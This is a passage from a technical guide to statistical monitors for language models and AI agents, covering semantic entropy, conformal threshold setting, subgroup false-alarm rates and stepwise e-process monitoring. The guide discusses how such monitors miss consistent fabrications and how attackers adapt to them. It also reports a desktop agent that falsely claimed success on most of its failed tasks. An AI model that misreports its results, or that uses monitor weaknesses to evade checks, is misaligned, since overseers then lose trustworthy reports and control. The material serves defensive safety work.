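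*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this blind spot by asking five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions. Each pair was a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. The paper counted an error as confident if the model gave the tokens of its wrong answer an average probability of at least 95%. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the instruction-trained versions made 560 to 2,061.

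Huang and colleagues then drew ten new samples at temperature 0.7 for questions that had produced confident errors. The errors persisted in 68.4% of cases for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. They also tested whether agreement among samples (self-consistency) could separate 500 confident wrong answers from 500 confident right ones for each model. Its AUROC was 0.535 on Mistral and 0.516 on Qwen, barely better than chance. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the persistence of errors to 44.1% and 49.5%, but the AUROC rose only to 0.548 and 0.525. The entropy of the model's token probabilities did better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732, but it requires access to the model.

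This was a deliberately hard test. A model that gives its answer a probability of 95% per token will usually repeat it, so there was little disagreement to measure. Confident errors made up only about 5% to 16% of the instruction-trained models' wrong answers. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on instruction-trained ones. Instruction training cannot fully explain the low score, because semantic entropy scored about 0.79 on the models that Farquhar and colleagues tested, which were also instruction-trained.

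In long answers, a false statement can also make later false statements look certain, because the model builds on what it has already written. For example, a biography that names the wrong university may then invent a professor there, and that claim can look quite certain given the first error. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied such chains in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the claim that started the chain. The later claims outnumbered the initial ones by 10,900 to 2,858. A monitor for long answers should therefore draw its samples from the original prompt, where the first error can still vary, and treat everything after a flagged claim as suspect.

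Supporters of these checks can reply that disagreement between samples still reveals arbitrary errors, and that the checks can be used alongside others. High disagreement is therefore a reason to raise an alarm or look something up, but low disagreement should never cancel an alarm from another monitor.

Bera and colleagues trained a classifier on 31 measurements, including semantic entropy, whether the answer changed when the model reasoned step by step, and whether it changed when the question was reworded. The classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. A version using only five calls to the model reached 0.78.

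Part of this gain may come from the classifier recognising which dataset a question came from, since the share of wrong answers ranged from 27% in one dataset to 85% in another. When Bera and colleagues trained and tested within single datasets, the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.75. It was lowest on yes-or-no questions and on questions that had no answer, where Mistral-7B consistently made something up. Other signals calculated from the same model's answers can also miss these consistent fabrications. An outside source of facts or a separate harm classifier is more likely to catch them.

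### Which harms disagreement can reveal

Disagreement among samples should be most useful for detecting harms that begin with a guess, such as an invented drug dose or a made-up legal precedent. The evidence for factual errors applies fairly directly to these cases. It may also apply to an AI agent that guesses the name of a file before deleting it. The operator can sample the agent's next command several times and compare the samples before running any of them. In one test, Li and colleagues applied a version of SelfCheckGPT based on text similarity to software tool calls, and it distinguished correct from incorrect calls with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.79. However, a correct call can still be harmful.

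Disagreement can also show that a model's refusals are unreliable. For the request in Larsen's tests that drew a mix of refusals, partial answers and full answers, grouping the 20 answers by label gives an entropy of 1.01 nats, higher than in the 6–3–1 example. But the entropy would be 0 for either 20 full answers or 20 refusals, so the operator also has to look at what the samples contain.

For this purpose the operator should group answers by how fully they comply with the request. Grouping by mutual entailment would separate two refusals that give different reasons, or two sets of dangerous instructions that list different materials, which would raise the entropy even when the samples don't differ in whether they comply. If a judge first labels each sample as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer, the entropy measures only how much the samples vary across those labels.

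Some harms should produce little disagreement between samples, including memorised dangerous instructions, a prejudice learned in training, and a consistent strategy of misleading users. But requests for stories or open-ended advice produce a lot of harmless disagreement, and a monitor that ignored this would raise many false alarms. The tests by Huang, Li, Bera, Mittal and their colleagues all scored answers as right or wrong, so they do not show how often disagreement would catch deception, sabotage or help with a crime. An operator who wants to use disagreement to detect these would need to test it on labelled examples first.

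### How many samples to draw

A few samples are enough to measure frequent disagreement. When Manakul and colleagues cut the number of samples from 20 to four, the correlation between their passage scores and human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Farquhar and colleagues chose ten samples for one-sentence answers.

Each extra sample requires a full generation, and comparing the samples takes more computation. If ten samples all agree, grouping them takes nine comparisons, each requiring the entailment model to check both directions. If they all differ, grouping can take 45 comparisons and up to 90 calls to the entailment model. SelfCheckGPT compares every sentence in a passage with every sample, so an eight-sentence passage with 20 samples needs 160 comparisons.

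Finding rare behavior takes many more samples. If a behavior has probability p in each sample and the samples are independent, the chance that it is absent from all K samples is (1 − p)ᴷ. To have a probability C of seeing it at least once, the operator needs

K ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a 95% chance, this is roughly 3/p when p is small:

| Chance of the behavior per sample | Absent from 5 samples | Absent from 10 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
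|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 149 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99% | 2,995 |

A behavior with a 2% chance per sample is absent from ten samples 82% of the time, and it takes 149 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even when it appears, it barely raises the semantic entropy. If 148 samples agree and one differs, the entropy is only 0.04 nats, compared with 0.33 when one answer out of ten differs. More samples make the estimate of overall disagreement more accurate, but a rare answer still contributes little to it.

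To find rare behavior, the operator has to check each sample for harm and raise an alarm if any reaches the threshold. This requires a very low false alarm rate per output. At 0.1% per output, 149 independent safe samples would still produce at least one false alarm 14% of the time. Sampling on this scale is practical before deployment or for a few suspicious inputs. For live traffic, five to ten samples are more realistic, and they will mostly reveal answers the model gives at least a quarter of the time.

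## Setting a threshold with a stated false alarm rate

The operator has to choose a monitor's threshold from a limited set of examples, whatever score the monitor uses. If the operator scores a validation set of safe cases and picks the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of them raise an alarm, the false alarm rate in use may still be well above 5%.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found a large gap of this kind when they used language models to screen emails for phishing and spam. They chose thresholds on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, aiming for a 1% false alarm rate. On 3,911 new legitimate emails, the rate was 0.8% for BERT (a small model they had trained for the task), 1.5% for GPT-4o and 4.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

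### Why the validation rate is too optimistic

Part of the problem is that the threshold depends on which safe cases happen to be in the sample. Suppose an operator has 500 safe cases and lowers the threshold until 25 of them (5%) raise an alarm. If the operator repeated this with many different sets of 500 safe cases, the true false alarm rate would average 5.2%, and it would exceed 5% for 55% of the sets.

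The bias grows when the operator tries several monitors and keeps the best one. A monitor with a true false alarm rate of 7% has about a 4% chance of raising 25 or fewer alarms on 500 safe cases. If the operator tests ten such monitors, each on its own 500 cases, there is about a 36% chance that at least one will appear to meet the 5% target. The operator should therefore make all other choices first, then set the threshold on fresh cases.

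With so many emails, Claude Sonnet 4's jump from 1% to 4% is far too large to be luck. Bista and colleagues attribute it to coarse scores. When they asked Claude for the probability that an email was phishing, it gave only 11 different values. Large groups of emails therefore shared the same score, and the operator could choose among only a few false alarm rates.

Accurate probabilities do not guarantee the intended false alarm rate either. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a monitor estimates the chance that an AI agent's run will succeed. Suppose that 99,000 runs get an estimate of 0.5%, 1,000 get 50%, and both estimates are correct. Then 495 runs in the large group and 500 in the small one succeed. An operator who flags every run with an estimate of 1% or less might expect a false alarm rate of at most 1%. But this flags 495 of the 995 successful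 runs, which is a false alarm rate of about 50%.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control removes the optimism in the measured false alarm rate by counting one extra false alarm. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) develops the method for many kinds of error, of which false alarms are among the simplest.

The operator collects a calibration set of n safe cases and scores them exactly as the monitor will in use. For any threshold λ, let k(λ) be the number of these cases whose scores reach λ. If α is the target false alarm rate, the operator picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

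(k(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 safe cases and a 5% target, k + 1 can be at most 0.05 × 501 = 25.05, so the rule allows 24 alarms. The operator places the threshold just above the 25th-highest score, so only the top 24 cases reach it. If any higher-ranked cases tie with the 25th, the threshold excludes them too, and fewer than 24 cases raise an alarm.

To state the guarantee, let R(λ) be the true false alarm rate at threshold λ, and let λ̂ be the threshold that the operator chose from the calibration set. Then

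E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α

where E is the average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. In words, an operator who follows this rule will get a false alarm rate of at most 5% on average, though the rate for any one calibration set may be higher.

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the next safe case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. When the new case is ranked with the 500 old ones, its score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. It raises an alarm only if it beats the 25th-highest calibration score, which puts it among the top 25 of the 501. The chance of that is 25/501, or 4.99%. If the operator had allowed 25 alarms on the calibration cases, the chance would have been 26/501, or 5.19%. The argument does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how good the score is.

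The method requires that raising the threshold never increases the error. The false alarm rate meets this requirement, but the share of alarms that are false does not, because it increases when a higher threshold removes a larger proportion of the true alarms than of the false ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can miss its target by almost any amount for measures that don't meet this requirement. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of these measures, provided that adding or removing one calibration case hardly changes the result.

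### A guarantee for nearly every calibration set

An operator has only one calibration set, so knowing the average false alarm rate over all possible sets may not be enough. For scores without ties, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the exact distribution of the true false alarm rate across calibration sets. It is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, where k is the number of alarms the operator allows among n safe cases. With 24 alarms allowed among 500 cases, the true rate exceeds 5% for 47% of calibration sets and 6.7% for one set in 20.

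The problem is worse with fewer cases. With 100 safe cases, conformal risk control allows four alarms, and the true false alarm rate exceeds 8.9% for one such set in 20. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, make the same criticism of these methods in engineering, where data for one aircraft part can be scarce. They argue for a guarantee about the single system the engineer has built.

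High-probability control offers this kind of guarantee. The operator chooses a small probability δ of drawing a misleading calibration set and gets

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

With α = 5% and δ = 10%, the true false alarm rate will be at most 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. Computer scientists call this a "probably approximately correct", or PAC, guarantee.

Sadhuka and colleagues get it with an order-statistic rule, which places the threshold at a particular rank among the sorted calibration scores. The operator finds the largest number of alarms k for which

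P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ

where Bin(n, α) is the number of alarms among n independent safe cases if each has probability α of raising one. For 500 cases and a 5% target, the sum is

P(Bin(500, 0.05) ≤ 18) = Σ C(500, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95⁵⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to 18, ≈ 0.086

For k = 19, the probability is 0.127, which is above the limit of 0.10. The operator can therefore allow at most 18 alarms, and sets the threshold just above the 19th-highest score.

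To see why this works, consider the ideal threshold, where the true false alarm rate is exactly 5%. The operator's threshold, the 19th-highest calibration score, is too low only if it falls below the ideal one. In that case, at most 18 of the 500 scores reach the ideal threshold. We would expect about 25 to reach it, and the chance of 18 or fewer is 8.6%. This argument requires the cases to be independent draws from the same distribution, which is a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability.

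Other high-probability rules are more cautious. Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also works for errors that are not simply yes or no. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a bound that holds for every threshold at once, but adds √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) to the rate measured on the calibration set. With 500 cases and δ = 10%, this margin is 5.5 percentage points, so the bound could not support a 5% target even if no calibration case raised an alarm. This table compares the other rules for 500 safe cases and a 5% target:

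| Rule | Alarms allowed | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% on the validation set | 25 | 5.2% | 55% |
| Conformal risk control | 24 | 5.0% | 47% |
| Order-statistic rule, 90% confidence | 18 | 3.8% | 9% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, 90% confidence | 16 | 3.4% | 3% |

The stronger guarantee reduces power. Conformal risk control may be enough for an operator who sets thresholds for hundreds of similar monitors, since the errors will roughly average out. The order-statistic rule is better for a single monitor whose false alarms would lock people out of their accounts.

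### How many safe cases the operator needs

Both rules fail if the calibration set is too small for the target. Conformal risk control needs 1/(n + 1) to be at most α, even when no calibration case raises an alarm. The ten safe outputs in the first section's example could therefore support no target below 1/11, or 9.1%. For the order-statistic rule, the chance that n safe cases raise no alarm at a true rate of α has to be at most δ, which gives

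n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

This is the same calculation as the one for finding a rare behavior by repeated sampling, so it gives the same numbers:

| Target false alarm rate | Conformal risk control | Order-statistic rule, 90% confidence | Order-statistic rule, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

With fewer calibration cases than the minimum, the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is one that no score can reach, so the monitor never raises an alarm. With exactly the minimum, the threshold has to be above every safe score in the calibration set, so a single unusually high score can push it very high. With 299 cases and a 1% target, the true false alarm rate would average only 0.33%, so the threshold would be stricter than necessary and the monitor would detect fewer unsafe cases.

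The two rules give closer results with more data. With 2,000 safe cases and a 5% target, conformal risk control allows 99 alarms and the order-statistic rule allows 87 at 90% confidence. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* suggests about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which for a 10% target typically gives a true rate between 8% and 12%. But busy services often need much lower targets. At a rate of 0.1%, a service with a million safe conversations a day would get 1,000 false alarms daily, and 1,000 calibration cases are too few to guarantee even that rate at 90% confidence.

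### Calibrating on whole conversations

A promise about conversations requires a calibration set of conversations. The operator records the worst score in each one:

M = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_T)

Here s₁ to s_T are the scores after each of the conversation's T steps, where a higher score means more danger, and M is the highest of them. The monitor raises an alarm at some point in the conversation if and only if M reaches the threshold. The operator can therefore apply either rule to 500 values of M from 500 safe conversations, and the guarantee will cover the conversation as a whole.

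Setting the threshold using each conversation's worst score requires no assumption about how the steps depend on one another. If the steps were independent, an operator who wanted a 5% false alarm rate for twenty-step conversations would need a rate of about 0.26% per step. However, a conversation about a sensitive but legitimate topic may produce high scores at many steps, and using the worst score accounts for this.

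The calibration conversations should be as long as the ones the monitor will check. If steps are independent and a threshold gives a 5% false alarm rate on ten-step conversations, the same threshold gives an 18.5% rate on forty-step conversations. Schirmer and colleagues point out that scores may also change systematically as an answer gets longer, which would make a single threshold too strict at some steps and too lenient at others. A monitor that accumulates evidence across steps, for example with an e-process, can address this.

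The monitor's score can be random, as long as the operator produces it the same way during calibration and deployment. If the monitor will draw five answers per prompt and raise an alarm when any of their scores reaches the threshold, the operator should calibrate on the highest of five scores per prompt. If it will average five readings by a judge, each calibration score should also be an average of five readings.

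Averaging can also make a coarse score more useful. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a temperature above zero and compared a single score per email with the average of three. Averaging raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. With a conformal threshold and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate stayed at about 0.5%, while power rose from 28.5% to 73.2%. Breaking tied scores at random is another remedy, but then the same email could raise an alarm on one run and not on the next.

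### Controlling missed detections instead

Sometimes a missed detection is much worse than a false alarm, for example when the monitor looks for help with making a biological weapon. The operator can then reverse the procedure and calibrate on unsafe cases. If m(λ) of n unsafe cases stay below the threshold, conformal risk control picks the highest threshold that satisfies

(m(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

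where ε is the target missed detection rate. With 100 unsafe cases and a 10% target, the monitor may miss nine of them. The order-statistic rule works in the same way, so a promise to miss at most 1% of unsafe cases, at 95% confidence, requires at least 299 unsafe examples.

The correction matters when calibration examples are scarce. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a check for citations that do not support their claims, meant to cover 90% of them. With 25 calibration cases, an uncorrected threshold covered 85% and a conformal one covered 92%. The difference disappeared at about 200 cases.

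A stated missed detection rate deserves less trust than a stated false alarm rate. Unsafe examples are usually hard to find in real traffic, so operators often write their own or hire people to attack the model. A guarantee on missed detections then covers only attacks like those in the calibration set. Real attackers can read about a monitor and change their methods, whereas ordinary users have no reason to try to set off false alarms.

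A single threshold may not meet both targets. The false alarm target sets a minimum threshold, and the missed detection target sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, the operator has to relax a target, find a better score or send cases that score between the two to a stronger check. When Schirmer and colleagues set the threshold to keep missed detections low, the false alarm rate was correspondingly high.

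### Why a guarantee does not make a weak score useful

A monitor that ignores its input and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time has a 5% false alarm rate, but it also catches only 5% of unsafe cases. The calibration rules guarantee the false alarm rate for any score, so the monitor's power, meaning the share of unsafe cases it catches, depends on how well the score separates safe cases from unsafe ones.

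Schirmer and colleagues compared two scores on Mistral-7B's mathematics solutions and found a large difference in power. With a false alarm target near 30%, a verifier trained to judge each step had power above 0.9, while the lowest log-probability that Mistral gave any token in the step had power of about 0.5. Measures that used the probabilities of all possible tokens did no better than the lowest log-probability.

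Mistral solved 26% of the problems correctly, so 1,000 solutions would include about 260 correct ones and 740 wrong ones. At these rates, either score would raise at most about 78 false alarms on the correct solutions. The trained verifier would catch more than 666 of the wrong ones, and the token probabilities about 370. An operator who looked only at false alarms would see no difference between the two monitors.

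Tests on harmful content showed the same pattern. A model trained to detect harm token by token had a power close to 1 on FineHarm, a dataset of single-turn exchanges similar to its training data. Llama Guard's power stayed below 0.8 on conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave. Because the tasks differed, the gap can't be attributed to training alone, but it shows that monitors with a false alarm guarantee can differ widely in power.

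Making the scores more accurate as probabilities helps little if the cases stay in the same order. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that uses a conformal threshold to decide which inputs a simpler model can handle. Recalibrating the scores cut their average probability error from 0.18 to 0.06, but the share of inputs that passed changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

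A monitor that looks adequate at a loose threshold can prove weak at a valid one. For Claude Sonnet 4, Bista and colleagues' conformal threshold lowered the false alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8% and the power from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o with one fixed score per email, the power fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which they considered too low to use. The operator should always report the power next to the false alarm rate, and should measure the power on unsafe cases that were not used to set the threshold.

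### When the assumptions fail

The guarantees depend on safe cases in use resembling those in the calibration set. Bista and colleagues bound the average false alarm rate when the two differ. If the total variation distance between the two distributions of safe cases is d, meaning that the probability of any event differs by at most d, the average rate is at most α + d. A distance of 3 percentage points could therefore raise a 5% rate to 8%. Operators rarely know d, so the bound mainly shows that small differences can raise the average rate only slightly.

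The false alarm rate often changes because the mix of topics changes. Suppose a monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% on programming conversations and 9% on medical ones. If each topic makes up half of the calibration set, the overall rate is 5%. If medical conversations then grow to 80% of the traffic, the overall rate rises to 7.4%, even though the rate for each topic is the same. An operator who knows the new mix can correct for it by giving more weight to the medical cases in the calibration set, as Angelopoulos and colleagues describe.

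Changes can also make a threshold too strict. *Green SARC* (2026) describes a system that predicts upper limits on the costs of AI agents' work. When the system set these limits using short conversations and applied them to long ones, the limits covered 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%, and the system rejected work needlessly.

Wrong labels can make the threshold too high or too low. Suppose 10 of the 500 cases labeled safe are unsafe and have the highest scores. Conformal risk control still allows 24 alarms, but only 14 of them are on safe cases, so the false alarm rate will be about 3% and the monitor will miss more unsafe cases than it should. If reviewers instead start with 510 safe cases and wrongly remove the ten with the highest scores, the threshold will allow 24 alarms among the remaining 500. It would also flag the ten removed cases, for a total of 34 out of 510, or 6.7%.

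This second mistake is easy to make when the monitor helps choose its own calibration set. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed safe emails may come from messages the system cleared automatically, analysts' reviews or customers' reports, and that each source is a biased sample. If the operator counts only automatically cleared cases as safe, the calibration set will leave out the monitor's false alarms. The operator should instead draw a random sample of traffic and have people label all of it, including high-scoring cases.

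Repeated samples of one prompt also do not count as independent cases. An operator might send 50 prompts to the model ten times each and treat the 500 answers as 500 safe cases. If some prompts reliably produce high scores, those answers contain much less information than 500 independent cases would. In the extreme case, all ten answers to each prompt get the same score, and the operator has only 50 independent cases. At a 5% target and 90% confidence, the order-statistic rule allows no alarms on 50 cases, compared with 18 on 500. The simplest solution is to use many different prompts and one answer to each. Several conversations from the same user, or several steps of the same task, raise the same problem.

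The operator can test these assumptions together by applying the finished threshold to a fresh sample of labelled traffic. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) recommends comparing the observed count with the binomial distribution, because even a perfect system will miss its stated rate by chance in a small sample. If the true false alarm rate is 5%, 500 independent safe cases will raise 34 or more alarms only 4.5% of the time, so a count that high is good evidence that the rate has gone up. A lower count is only weak reassurance, since a monitor with a true rate of 7% would raise fewer than 34 alarms about 40% of the time.

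### What an average can hide about particular groups

When the false alarm rate over all safe conversations is α = 5%, the rate for some users can be much higher. A group that produces a share p of the safe conversations can have a rate as high as α/p, which is 50% for a group that produces 10% of them. People who write in a less common language, or nurses who ask about overdoses, could have half of their safe conversations interrupted while the overall rate stays at 5%.

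The same arithmetic applies to missed detections. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which hidden text in an email or web page changes what an AI agent does. They monitored the separate fields of each action, such as the recipient of a payment or the body of a message. Fields that set the target of an action made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% limit on missed attacks over all fields could permit a miss rate of about 8% on target fields. In one benchmark, a monitor with a 10% overall limit missed attacks on 2.9% of all fields but let through every attack on a target field.

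The usual remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group, which gives each one its own guarantee but requires enough data from every group. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, each model had 145 to 531 target fields for calibration, enough to support a 1% limit. Fields holding passwords or other credentials were much rarer, with at most 22 in any calibration set, and the lowest limits they could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled the rarest types of field, so the guarantee covered the pool and not each type within it.

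When an operator sets a separate threshold for each group, the guarantees may not all hold at once. With ten independent groups at 90% confidence each, the chance that all ten meet their targets may be as low as 35%. Using 99% confidence for each group gives at least 90% confidence in all ten together, but with a 5% target false alarm rate, this requires at least 90 safe cases per group. Even then, a group the operator did not think to define, such as users with an unusual combination of language and topic, can have a much higher false alarm rate than the larger group that contains it.

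## Checking at every step without piling up false alarms

A monitor can check a long conversation or an AI agent's work after every step, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 5% per step and the steps are independent, a safe run has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 steps, as in the earlier example, and a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) over 100.

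The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Valentin describes for checks at several levels at once. The operator divides the target false alarm rate by the number of checks, so a 5% target for a twenty-step run allows 0.25% per step. This works even if the steps depend on one another. But the operator has to know the maximum number of steps in advance, and a higher maximum means a stricter threshold. The operator also tests each step separately, so ten mildly suspicious steps in a row may not raise an alarm.

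To catch such a run, the monitor has to add up evidence across steps. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it assumes the data are tested only once. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies with no real effect and tested each study's data 100 times at the 5% level as the data accumulated. In 37.6% of the studies, at least one test gave a false positive. This rate is below the 99.4% expected from 100 independent tests because each test reuses the earlier data, but it keeps rising with more tests. A method designed for repeated testing gave false positives in only 2.2% of the studies.

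### Evidence as a fair bet

Methods of this kind treat monitoring as gambling. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and at every step bets all of it that something is wrong. The bets have to be fair, so the gambler's wealth does not grow on average if nothing is wrong. If the gambler becomes rich anyway, that is good evidence that something is wrong.

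If the operator knows how often each observation occurs in safe and unsafe runs, the natural bet is the likelihood ratio:

multiplier = P(observation if unsafe) / P(observation if safe)

Suppose a check flags 5% of steps in safe runs and 20% of steps in unsafe ones, independently at each step. A flag multiplies the evidence by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and a step without a flag multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. The bet is fair because the average multiplier in a safe run is

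0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1

The running product of these multipliers is an e-process, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 while nothing is wrong, whenever the operator chooses to stop. Ville's inequality limits how often an e-process can become large by chance:

P(the evidence ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 100. If the chance of ever getting there were 2%, the gambler's average final wealth would be at least 0.02 × 100 = 2, but fair bets keep the average at or below 1. The chance is therefore at most 1%. For the same reason, the operator can check the evidence after every step of a run of any length, raise an alarm when it reaches 1/α, and keep the false alarm rate per run at or below α.

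With α at 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 100. Three flags in a row bring it to 64 and a fourth to 256, so four flags in a row are enough. Most unsafe runs take longer because the flags are spread out. The logarithm of the evidence rises on average by

0.2 ln 4 + 0.8 ln 0.842 ≈ 0.14 per step

and has to reach ln 100 ≈ 4.61, so a typical unsafe run takes roughly 33 steps. By comparison, a monitor that raised an alarm at the first flag would take about five steps, but it would also raise an alarm in 64% of safe twenty-step runs.

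The likelihood ratio method goes back to Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test. Wald's test also has a lower threshold, at which it stops and concludes that nothing is wrong. Stopping there makes sense when inspecting a batch of goods, but an AI agent that has behaved well for 50 steps can still do something harmful on the next.

### When the danger starts late

A long safe period also makes an e-process slower to react. In the example, the logarithm of the evidence falls by about 0.09 per safe step, so after 50 safe steps the evidence is typically around 0.009. If the run then turns unsafe, the evidence takes about 67 steps to reach 100 instead of 33, because it starts from this lower value.

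A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − k)

Here Sₜ is the suspicion score at step t, and k is an allowance that makes the total drift down during normal behavior. Resetting the total to zero erases earlier decreases, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. The operator has to set the threshold from the highest total in each of a set of safe runs, using the calibration rules for whole conversations.

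Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested such a monitor on an agent that operated a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks, and in 64 of those it ended by claiming success. The monitor combined six signals, including how much text the agent wrote and whether it used phrases such as "not working". With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. An e-process-style alternative also stayed within the target, at 9.7%. It raised alarms earlier but caught fewer failures.

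Failed runs tend to be longer, so run length could account for most of the monitor's power. An alarm that went off after a fixed number of steps caught 34% of failures at the same target, compared with 41% for the full monitor on runs not used to calibrate it. The monitor caught no failures on document and media-player tasks, where the agent typically failed quickly and without visible trouble. The failures were also ordinary task failures by an agent that was not trying to avoid detection.

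### When the bets are not fair

Ville's inequality allows steps to depend on one another, but each bet has to be fair given everything that has already happened in the run, not just on average over all safe runs. Suppose the check flags 40% of steps in a legitimate conversation about drug overdoses. The average multiplier is then 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.842 = 2.1, and the evidence will soon reach 100 even though the conversation is safe.

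*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) reports an extreme case. Its monitor was designed to detect lasting changes in the errors of systems that forecast quantities such as electricity use and road traffic, with a 5% false alarm rate per run. If the monitor's assumptions had held, at most about seven of the 135 runs on unaltered data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did.

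On artificial independent scores, the monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs, so its software was not the only cause. The real data may have contained genuine changes, but all 60 runs still raised an alarm when Han and Qu fed the whole system artificial data with no change in it. The system's scores therefore broke the monitor's assumptions, though the test did not show which part of the system was responsible. One source of dependence between scores was the overlap between consecutive forecasts, which each covered 96 time steps and shared 95 of them.

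The alarms also did harm, because each one made the system adapt more aggressively. In one case this turned a brief error into a much larger one. Language models differ from forecasting systems, but the operator should still test the finished monitor on runs known to be safe and count the alarms before relying on a threshold of 1/α.

### Learning the evidence from examples

In practice, nobody knows the exact probability of each score in safe and unsafe runs. E-valuator, the method that Sadhuka and colleagues developed, estimates the likelihood ratio from labelled examples. A verifier, which is a model that rates an agent's progress, gives a score after each step. The evidence after step t is

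Mₜ = p(s₁, …, sₜ if the run fails) / p(s₁, …, sₜ if it succeeds)

This compares whole sequences of scores, so it doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

Estimating the probability of every possible sequence would be hard, so E-valuator trains a simple classifier for each step. The classifier estimates the chance g that the run will succeed, given the scores so far. If a share π of all runs succeed, Bayes' rule gives

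Mₜ = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and after five steps the classifier estimates a 20% chance that this run will succeed. The evidence for failure is 0.8/0.2 × 0.6/0.4 = 6, which means the scores so far are six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

If the ratio is estimated, the bets may no longer be exactly fair. In the earlier example, suppose the operator believes the check flags 4% of steps in safe runs, but the true figure is 5%. A flag now multiplies the evidence by 5, and a step without a flag multiplies it by 0.833, so the average multiplier in a safe run is 1.04. Over 50 steps, the expected evidence grows to 7.7, and the limit on the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 7.7%.

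E-valuator therefore sets its threshold from labelled runs instead of using 1/α. It trains the classifiers on half of the runs. For each successful run in the other half, it records the highest value that Mₜ reached, then applies the order-statistic rule to these values to get the threshold. The guarantee then holds with high confidence over calibration sets, and a poor estimate of the ratio only reduces the monitor's power.

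A calibrated threshold can also increase power, because 1/α limits false alarms in runs of any length and is stricter than necessary for short ones. In the flag example, a threshold of 100 gives a false alarm rate of about 0.2% in twenty-step runs and catches 30% of unsafe runs. Lowering the threshold to 30 keeps the false alarm rate just under 1% and catches 46%.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three mathematics datasets and three question-answering datasets, with two tool-using agents and the model Claude Sonnet 4. It kept the false alarm rate per run below the target on all six. Its power was at least as high as that of any other method that met the target. This table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a target of 40%:

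| Monitor | False alarm rate per run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, with no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, with one calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The single calibrated threshold produced less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed. This may be because the verifier, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote its probabilities as text, and coarse scores leave few thresholds to choose from. A false-alarm target of 40% is also far too high for most safety monitors.

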